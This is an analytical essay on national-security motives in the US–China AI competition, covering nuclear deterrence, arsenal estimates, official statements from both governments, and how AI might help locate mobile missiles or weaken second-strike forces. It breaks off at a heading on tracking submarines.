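# National security and fear of nuclear war as reasons for the US–China competition in AI

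## What are the two countries competing over, and what does nuclear deterrence rest on?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete in AI research, chip manufacturing, military applications and exports. They compete partly for money and partly out of fear, because each government worries about what the other could do with more capable AI. Some of the gravest worries concern nuclear weapons. How reasonable those worries are depends on what the two countries are competing over and on what keeps nuclear-armed states from attacking each other.

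### Several races

The United States and China compete most visibly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies train these models on specialised chips in very large data centres, so the two countries also compete for the chips and the electricity to run them. Some people in both countries' AI industries have the more distant goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all of them.

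People in Washington tend to call all of this "the AI race". In *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, objected that the US government was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, much as it had treated the space race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes and questions the belief behind this view, that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage. The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

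Kahl and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had already proposed a different picture in *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. Their summary of that essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes at least five races. The first is the sprint for AGI. The second is to turn AI into military and intelligence strength, and the third is to spread it through the whole economy, including factories. The fourth is over whose chips, data centres and technical standards the rest of the world builds on. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety, and Kahl and Mitre want both to avoid it.

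They thought the United States narrowly led the first race, with the best Chinese models only months behind, but that its position in the other four was far more precarious. It is unclear what being ahead in the fifth would mean. They pointed out that the Pentagon buys technology slowly, while the Chinese state directs civilian firms and the armed forces to work together, and that China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

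In 2026 the American lead is plainest in computing power. US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms around ten percent, according to Kahl in Foreign Affairs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. It adds that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models and their adoption by people and businesses. If that is right, China is only partly competing in the race where the United States has its biggest lead.

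Much of the security argument depends on whether the AI race has a finish line. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the other races hardly matter and a lead of a few months justifies almost any sacrifice. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) rejects this premise because AI has no clear endpoint like the atomic bomb or the moon landing. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters much more than being first at the frontier. On either view, the runner-up catches up, or overtakes by using the technology better, so coming second is much less frightening. Nobody has built AGI, so neither side of this debate can point to an example. Kahl and Mitre say only that the first mover's advantage "may not prove decisive", which seems about as much as the evidence allows.

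### How deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat fails if the opponent can destroy the weapons before anyone fires them, so the number of weapons a state owns matters less than the number it would have left after the worst attack its opponent could mount. A state that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, suggests that keeping this capability secure is perhaps the most important reason why all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernising their arsenals.

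When two states both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other's cities no matter who strikes first. This mutual vulnerability removes the reason to strike first, since the attacker would lose its own cities anyway. It also requires relatively few weapons. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, recounts that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany completely. A leader who reasons that way would consider a handful of surviving warheads enough for deterrence.

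Counterforce is the attempt to escape this condition by attacking the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is a disarming first strike. The attacker has to find the weapons and hit them before the victim can move or launch them. Missile defences then have to stop whatever the victim manages to fire back.

States protect their weapons against this in different ways. Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. An opponent knows where they are, so their survival depends on how tough and numerous they are. Missiles on trucks survive by moving and hiding, as do those on submarines, which is why the older nuclear powers have long prized submarines. Silos are also vulnerable because many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy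 the missiles in up to ten silos, so a country that shoots first can destroy more missiles than it uses.

But missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which include early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and communication links, warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. A senator told a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) that NC3 "underpins all aspects of nuclear deterrence". An attacker who cut the communication links could in principle disarm a country without touching most of its missiles. Many NC3 systems already use AI. Much about that use is secret, but Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and is not involved in launch authority or targeting.

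A state that doubts its silos would survive an attack can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons when sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) describes what the US Defense Department believes China can now do. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then probably confirm it. The United States and Russia likewise require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone authorises a launch. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so a leader has some time to decide, but only sensor readings to base the decision on.

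In testimony to Congress, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese "policy shift" towards launching on warning. The Chinese government still says its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. The two are compatible in principle, because a launch on warning counts as retaliation if the warning is true.

### The two arsenals

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| Warheads | United States | China |
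|---|---|---|
| Deployed (on missiles or at bases with operational forces) | 1,770 | perhaps 34 |
| In storage, available for use | 1,930 | 586 |
| **Military stockpile** | **3,700** | **620** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none counted |
| Total | 5,042 | 620 |

About 970 of the deployed American warheads are on submarines, which are the hardest part of any arsenal to find. China has six missile submarines, about 320 new silos in three desert fields, and mobile launchers, but it appears to keep the great majority of its warheads stored separately from its missiles. The figure of 34 is uncertain because it rests partly on what US officials have said privately about Chinese submarines that may carry nuclear weapons on patrol.

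Other counts of the Chinese stockpile agree closely. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put it at about 600 warheads in July, and the Pentagon's December 2025 report put it in the "low 600s" through 2024. The American figure is more firmly based because it can be compared with an official count, but the last one, 3,748 warheads, dates from September 2023, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Outsiders now have less data to check such numbers against because New START, under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026. China never accepted limits on the size of its arsenal.

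Forecasts of China's arsenal differ. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. On SIPRI's estimates, China added about 20 in 2025 and would have to add around 95 a year, nearly five times as many, to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. The Pentagon's figures imply that China added close to 95 a year from 2020 to 2024, so its forecast assumes that the recent slowdown will not last. President Trump went further in November 2026. "They'll catch us within 10 years," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. If he meant the whole stockpile, China would need to add some 300 warheads a year for a decade, about three times its average for 2020 to 2024 on the Pentagon's figures.

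American officials nonetheless speak of China as an equal. In *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that the United States will have to deter "two nuclear peers", China and Russia. The Federation of American Scientists, where Korda works, rejects the word "peer" for China. The Federation is right about warhead numbers, because even 1,000 Chinese warheads would equal only about 27 percent of the present US stockpile.

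The gap matters because a small arsenal has little to spare. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let a state have *N* warheads, let an attacker destroy a fraction *k* of them, and let missile defences stop *d* of those that the victim fires back. The number that arrive is then

*N* × (1 − *k*) − *d*, or zero if that comes out negative.

Suppose that a first strike destroys 95 percent of an arsenal (*k*) and that the attacker's defences can stop 20 of the surviving warheads (*d*). A country with 3,700 warheads could still land 165 on the attacker, and a country with 620 could land 11, which is enough to deter in both cases. If better sensors raise *k* to 99 percent, the larger arsenal could still land 17 warheads, but the smaller one would have only about six left after the strike, and the defences would stop them all.

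This calculation is crude because it treats every warhead as equally exposed, though a submarine at sea is much harder to find than a silo, and assumes the attacker's timing is perfect. It also leaves out the uncertainty that helps the smaller state. No attacker can know *k* beforehand, and a president told that a strike will probably destroy everything must still consider the chance that it won't. But the calculation shows why the same improvement in tracking or missile defence can be a minor problem for one country and a grave one for the other. Zhang names the survival of China's forces against these two threats as the main reason for its build-up. AI would change *k* if it helped an attacker find and hit weapons that used to be hidden.

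Chinese researchers are increasingly concerned that American AI could make China's missiles easier to destroy, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The studies are evidence of what Chinese experts fear, but they do not establish that AI can locate the missiles.

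### Three security motives

People who say the two countries compete in AI "for security" may mean any of three motives, and each calls for different policies.

A government may want an advantage over its rival. This aim can be moderate, as in Kahl and Mitre's second race, for military and intelligence strength, or extreme, as in seeking a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. A government with this motive is satisfied only if it is ahead, so two such governments cannot both be satisfied.

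A government that wants to protect its own deterrent does not have to lead in anything, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack and its orders would get through. AI may help, for instance by sorting real warnings from false ones, but so may more submarines or an agreement between the two sides not to interfere with each other's deterrents. Such a government might well care more about a rival's satellites and image-recognition software than about who reaches AGI first.

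The last motive is to prevent a catastrophe caused by the other side's AI, which could happen even if the rival intends no harm. Kahl and Mitre's "race to the bottom" includes misuse by rogue states or non-state groups, unintended military escalation, and loss of control over a superintelligent system. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may decide to race in the strict sense, which means speeding up AI development, with less caution, because a rival might get there first. But one that sees haste as the danger will want both countries to slow down. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to compete hard, but they also recommend that it begin sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing.

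Evidence for one of these motives is often poor evidence for another. China's 320 silos are good evidence of how its leaders see the survival of their missiles, but almost no evidence of whether those leaders want AGI before the Americans. American spending on data centres is just as hard to interpret, because the companies paying for them have customers to serve and would be building many of them even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

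## What security reasons do Washington and Beijing give?

Both governments have publicly explained why they want more capable AI. Their explanations show which fears officials think are worth invoking, but are imperfect evidence of motive, because officials may cite national security to get funding from a legislature or to prevent regulation. American officials speak of a race far more openly than Chinese officials do, and neither group says much about nuclear weapons when explaining its AI policies.

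### American reasons

The most direct call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). (The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.) All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted the government to pay AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. They defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people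 call superintelligence.

The recommendation contains a goal and some tools for achieving it, but no argument that the United States must achieve it first. Individual commissioners made that argument afterwards. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That may well be true, but a country can exploit a technology that another country invented, so his argument supports rapid adoption at least as well as racing to build AGI.

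The Commission only advises. The Trump administration set its own policy eight months later, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump called it "a national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces this passage. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also cited both prosperity and security when the plan came out. The law firm Katten quotes him as saying that winning the race was "non-negotiable" and that the world should continue to run on American technology.

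The plan's policies, like the reasons for it, are mixed. The White House summary lists thirty policies under three pillars. By a rough count, a little over a third concern defence, security or keeping technology away from adversaries, such as military adoption of AI, high-security data centres, biosecurity and the enforcement of export controls. Most of the others concern building, growth and science, such as faster permits for chip factories, a larger electricity grid and better scientific datasets. Only one of the thirty names China, and it is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. AGI does not appear in the summary, so the administration adopted the Commission's language of a race but not AGI as the goal.

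The Pentagon has come closest to racing in the strict sense. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so that "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

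The memorandum requires the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements not set by law, and staff must weigh risks as if the country were at war. Seven lead projects, which include AI agents for battle management and a scheme to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", report progress every month. These measures all concern how fast the military uses models that companies have already built. Hegseth did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and he referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without naming China. In Kahl and Mitre's terms, he was entering the second race, for military and intelligence strength, and leaving the first to private companies and their investors.

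Hegseth gave a more defensive reason in public remarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*. He said the United States must have military AI dominance so that no adversary can use the technology to put American interests and citizens at risk. A government that wants only to protect itself can stop once its forces are safe enough. But if it believes that only dominance will keep it safe, it will want everything an aggressive government would want, and an observer in Beijing would have little evidence to tell whether its aims were defensive or aggressive.

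Trump's own statements of September 2026 are shorter and vaguer. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he said that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he repeated the slogan in capitals on Truth Social, his social media platform, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump did not say what the winner would gain, but Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), a sympathetic article, interprets the slogan as referring to economic strength, military dominance and global power.

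When Trump gave a reason for wanting AI, it was economic. In another post that day, he predicted that AI and data centres would be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also claimed that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. He gave no source for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with what Xi has said elsewhere about the dangers of AI. In these statements, Trump uses China mainly as a reason not to regulate American companies.

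Nuclear weapons do not appear in any of these American explanations except in the comparison with the Manhattan Project, though the classified annexes to Hegseth's memorandum may discuss them. American officials do worry about China's nuclear forces, as Kadlec's testimony about "two nuclear peers" showed. But the reason they gave here for racing in AI was the wish for both a military and an economic advantage, not that worry.

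### Chinese reasons

China's basic statement of its aims in AI is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan starts from the premise that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for strengthening their competitiveness and protecting their security. Its goal was for China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study of Chinese military writing, quotes the plan's defence passages. Under the plan, AI should support military command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. Integrating military with civilian work is one of its six main tasks.

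China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan gives economic and social reasons for developing AI as well as defence. It calls AI a new engine of economic growth and sets a target for 2030 of more than one trillion yuan from the core AI industry and ten times as much from related industries. It also describes AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, because it could help the authorities detect public moods and respond early. None of the American documents gives a similar reason to do with social stability.

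Later policy has leaned further towards the economy. In August 2025 the State Council published guidelines for an initiative called "AI Plus", which aims to put AI into research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines call for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Meeting these targets requires wide deployment, which China could not achieve by training one exceptional model and keeping it secret. The Communist Party leadership's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) also call for AI Plus across the economy and for China to seize the lead in industrial applications.

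Xi has also given security reasons, but they differ from Trump's. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that AI was a strategic means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told it that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and he asked for work strongly oriented towards applications. He also called for China to master advanced chips and basic software so that it controls its own AI systems from the hardware up, which reflects a fear of dependence. If a country buys its best chips abroad, a foreign government can cut off the supply, as American export controls had already shown. Self-reliance protects China against that even if it never leads the world in AI.

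Fear of military inferiority is clearest in defence documents. Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into mechanisation (tanks, ships and aircraft), informatisation (sensors and networks) and "intelligentisation", in which AI helps to run unmanned weapons and speeds up command decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards its informatised form, with intelligent warfare approaching. It acknowledges that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and it lists technological surprise and a growing generation gap in technology as risks to China's military security. In 2022 Xi told the Party congress that the armed forces should pursue all three kinds of modernisation together.

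The military reason Chinese leaders give for developing AI is largely a fear of falling behind. They give it mostly in documents about the armed forces, while the documents that guide the civilian AI effort are about industry, services and self-reliance. In Washington, by contrast, the military and economic reasons usually appear in the same paragraph.

### What Chinese military writers have said

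The Lancaster study offers a less official view. The researchers searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for every article with the words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. This gave them 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. The articles' writers were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The researchers reviewed each article and used software to count words and identify which ones appeared next to each other.

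Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States. More than a third don't, even though a single passing reference would count. By word count, which is a more informative measure, the United States comes up more often than all other countries combined, although the writers also looked at Russia, Israel, Japan and several European countries.

The timing suggests that American actions set off much of the interest. The earliest article, from 1988, describes American work on computer systems for military decisions and includes a call for "some sense of urgency" in China. Very few articles followed until 2015, when the number began to rise quickly. The Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, and many Chinese strategists understood it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat one of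 the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited article in the collection explains how AlphaGo worked and what an army could learn from it.

Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, argued for haste in another paper of the same year. He thought that an army could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and in informatisation by patient accumulation. With intelligentisation, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. This is close to the first-mover argument that American commissioners made about AGI eight years later, but Hu was worried about being last and wanted to catch up in order to avoid defeat. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, reasoned in the same way in 2017. He wrote that the Americans were trying to widen the gap, and that being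 backward means being controlled by others.

The researchers call this attitude anxiety and pair it with imitation. Chinese writers borrowed American concepts and terms and urged China to learn from American programmes. The researchers also treat China's 2017 national plan as an imitation, because the White House had published two reports on AI strategy in 2016 and outside analysts found close similarities. The evidence of anxiety among these writers is good, but there is weaker evidence that national policy copied America's. Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, and two governments facing the same technology might write similar plans without much copying.

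All 140 articles are openly available academic writing, not official policy. The researchers saw no internal documents and warn that the articles do not represent the Chinese military's official stance. Their selection also favours enthusiasts, since people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title probably think the combination is important. Two writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that a hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few others did. Many of the others worked for institutions that stand to gain from larger military AI budgets, so they have reason to argue that America is ahead, whatever they privately believe. The collection ends in 2022, before the current competition over frontier models had properly begun.

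*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* concludes that Beijing's strategic anxiety is no less significant than Washington's, but the articles show anxiety only among people who write about military AI in Chinese journals. The white paper's passage on a generation gap is better evidence of what the leadership thinks, and it also suggests anxiety.

### Growth, control, prestige and profit

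Security is a popular explanation of the competition partly because it fits nearly everything. A data centre, for example, can serve a bank or an air force. Testing this explanation against others requires cases in which a government that cared mostly about security would act differently from one that cared mostly about something else.

The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government seeking AI dominance above all else would keep its best chips from its main rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. A defender of the sales could reply that they give the United States an advantage by keeping China dependent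 on American technology. Rubio's wish for a world that runs on American technology fits that reply, but a government that mostly wanted the revenue would also give this reason.

According to Townhall, the G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed in August 2026 to non-binding principles that favour light regulation of AI and discourage new agencies to oversee it. Asking a rival to regulate lightly makes more sense for governments that want growth and export markets than for governments whose main fear is that rival's unsafe AI.

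Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is deeply suspicious of Beijing's military aims, gives evidence for the economic explanation of China's AI push. It describes a government struggling with a property collapse, weak consumer demand and graduates who cannot find suitable jobs. It says Xi has responded with massive subsidies for high-tech manufacturing, including AI, partly to earn more from exports. AI Plus looks like a continuation of that policy, and China would have strong reasons to adopt something like it even without a military rival.

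The commissioners also list surveillance and the suppression of dissent among the purposes of Chinese technology policy, and the 2017 plan's passage on social stability supports this. The wish to protect the regime from its own citizens explains why the Party invests in AI, but it does much less to explain a competition with the United States. Police who want to recognise faces need a system that is good enough, and they gain little from having a better one than the Americans. If the Party fears losing control of information, it even has a reason to hold back models whose output it cannot predict.

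Prestige is harder to test as a motive, because governments seldom admit to it. The reaction to AlphaGo is suggestive. Although the program only played a board game, its victories shocked the Chinese public as well as the defence community, and foreign observers compared the effect to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Action Plan's introduction compares AI to the space race, and so did Kuiken in his interview. The first Moon landing brought the United States more prestige than military power, so the comparison suggests a wish to be seen to win. But a few comparisons are weak evidence, and the people who made them may only have meant that the effort should be large.

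The Commission's proposed programme would have directed public money to leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and Helberg was advising the head of the software company Palantir while serving on the Commission. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They draw partly on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper about technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three colleagues. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier interest groups that had privileged information, stood to profit from confrontation and exaggerated foreign threats. As an example of the industry's language, they quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

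This explanation is fairly strong, but it has two limits. First, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, and the same goes for Wang Li and his employer. Second, in September 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei that development should slow down, and Trump responded by pointing to China. If he had only been repeating what AI companies told politicians, he should have stopped talking about a race when several of their leaders did. He may have been listening to other businesses, or he may believe what he says about the race. Associated Press also reported that he kept supporting data centres while politicians of both parties were backing away from them before an election, which looks more like belief in growth than obedience to a lobby.

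### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The American case for rushing to build superintelligence depends on China trying to build it first. If China is trying, the American fear of losing at least has a real basis. But if China mainly wants to use AI in its factories, offices and armed forces, then the first of Kahl and Mitre's races is largely between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh takes a strong form of the second view. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues argue more carefully that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology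 controls of the nuclear arms race. Their reading deserves some caution, because they rely mostly on commentary and journalism for China's intentions and want the United States to stop racing. But it agrees with Brookings' finding that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and their adoption.

Chinese military writers discussed an AI arms race in Chinese journals, for Chinese readers. This does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because Hu and Wang wanted better command systems and weapons, which an army can want without considering superintelligence. Americans are therefore wrong to cite such writing as proof that Beijing wants to reach AGI first.

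Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest in AGI or superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was ultimately heading toward superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report about such talk in China. But Wu was describing a company's ambition, and the state's AI Plus guidelines measure success by how widely AI is used.

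Spending and computing figures show that China is not racing at full speed to build superintelligence. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of what Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Chinese firms have around a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. China could not win a race at that rate unless the Americans were wasting most of their money. But the figures would look much the same whether China did not want to race or wanted to and could not get the chips. They therefore don't show what China would do with more computing power, which is what American planners most want to know.

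Openness is a better test because it is a choice. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their best models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage would presumably stop its leading companies from publishing them, but Beijing has not. Washington also supports openness, and "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" is one of the thirty policies in the White House's plan. On this evidence, neither government acts as though it fully believes that the first superintelligence would be decisive.

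On balance, the evidence suggests that China's main aim for now is to adopt AI widely. That weakens one American reason for racing, the fear that Beijing is about to reach superintelligence first. But military leaders in both countries still have reason to worry, because even ordinary AI can make an army much more dangerous, and Chinese leaders have said openly that they want their army to use it.

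## Could AI let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces?

Analysts usually discuss four ways AI might help a country escape nuclear retaliation. AI might find the opponent's mobile missiles, track its submarines, disable the NC3 systems that carry its orders, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles the opponent still managed to fire. China has more to fear from these advances than the United States, which has far more warheads and many more of them at sea.

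### How thorough a first strike must be

Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is then *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (*q*) | Chance that none survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers will still face retaliation more often than not. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one, and that figure has to cover every step of the attack. An attacker who finds 99 percent of the launchers and destroys 99 percent of those has only about a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, and a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

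Silos are the easiest targets, because the attacker knows where they are. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They summarised the article in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, where they estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. In 1985, then, an attacker would have needed 49 such warheads per silo to reach a *q* of 0.99. By 2017 two were enough, and a third would raise *q* to 0.999. (This assumes that the warheads fail independently, which is generous to the attacker.)

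Attacking each of China's roughly 320 new silos with three warheads would take 960 warheads, more than half of all those the United States has deployed, and would still leave about a 27 percent chance that at least one silo survived. China could also launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the warheads arrived. The gain in accuracy came from better missile guidance and better navigation on submarines, and AI had little to do with it. AI matters more for attacking weapons whose location the attacker does not know.

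The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent, because in a real attack many would be shared. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker's software has learned the wrong idea of what a launcher looks like, and that *q* is 0.5 if it has and 0.999 if it hasn't. The average *q* is then about 0.974, for which the formula gives a 7 percent chance of complete success. The true chance is 86 percent. But if the software is wrong, about 50 launchers survive and destroy the attacker's cities. Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely than the formula implies, and failure much worse. No adviser could confidently tell a president whether the chance of such a software error is 1 percent or 20 percent.

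A single failure can also stop all of the defender's surviving launchers at once. If a cyberattack has a 30 percent chance of stopping every launch order, the chance of no retaliation is at least 30 percent, even when *q* is 0.95 and several launchers survive. China appears to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so after a surprise attack in peacetime its surviving launchers might have no warheads to fire. China could load the warheads in a crisis, and an attacker would have to worry that China had already started.

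People also disagree about how much an imperfect strike is worth. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the non-profit 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that most academics think destroying 90 percent of an opponent's weapons is almost worthless, since the rest would still devastate the attacker. He said US policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could matter a great deal without bringing *q* close to 1, and Chinese planners have to consider that American planners may hold it.

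### Finding mobile missiles

Lieber and Press recall that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, and human analysis may now be the bottleneck. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could examine them much faster, and developers can start training it with pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

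In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a mobile launcher could be, so AI can help by shrinking that area without pinpointing the launcher. The area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. On open ground, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 80 square kilometres after five minutes and about 2,800 after half an hour. Doubling the launcher's speed also quadruples the area the attacker must cover, and the defender can build faster trucks without advanced AI.

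FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile". *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined radar satellites, one of the main tools for finding mobile missiles, and the ways to defeat them. It found that several countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that the satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable. Both may be right, since an attacker's ability to find and destroy missiles can grow for a long time before it is enough to disarm an opponent. The thesis is the better guide to whether radar alone could make that possible, but a real attacker would combine radar with intercepted signals and spies.

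The defender's countermeasures are mostly low-tech. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers. If 100 real launchers move among 400 convincing decoys, the attacker has to track and hit 500 targets. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, though this would be very provocative.

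Camouflage can also fool image-recognition software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an analysis of threats to AI that reads satellite images, cites research on patterned patches that hide objects from automated detection. A defender who has such a trick will not use it where the attacker can learn from it, so the attacker might discover it only after the strike had failed. This kind of shared error could leave half of the launchers intact.

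### Tracking submarines

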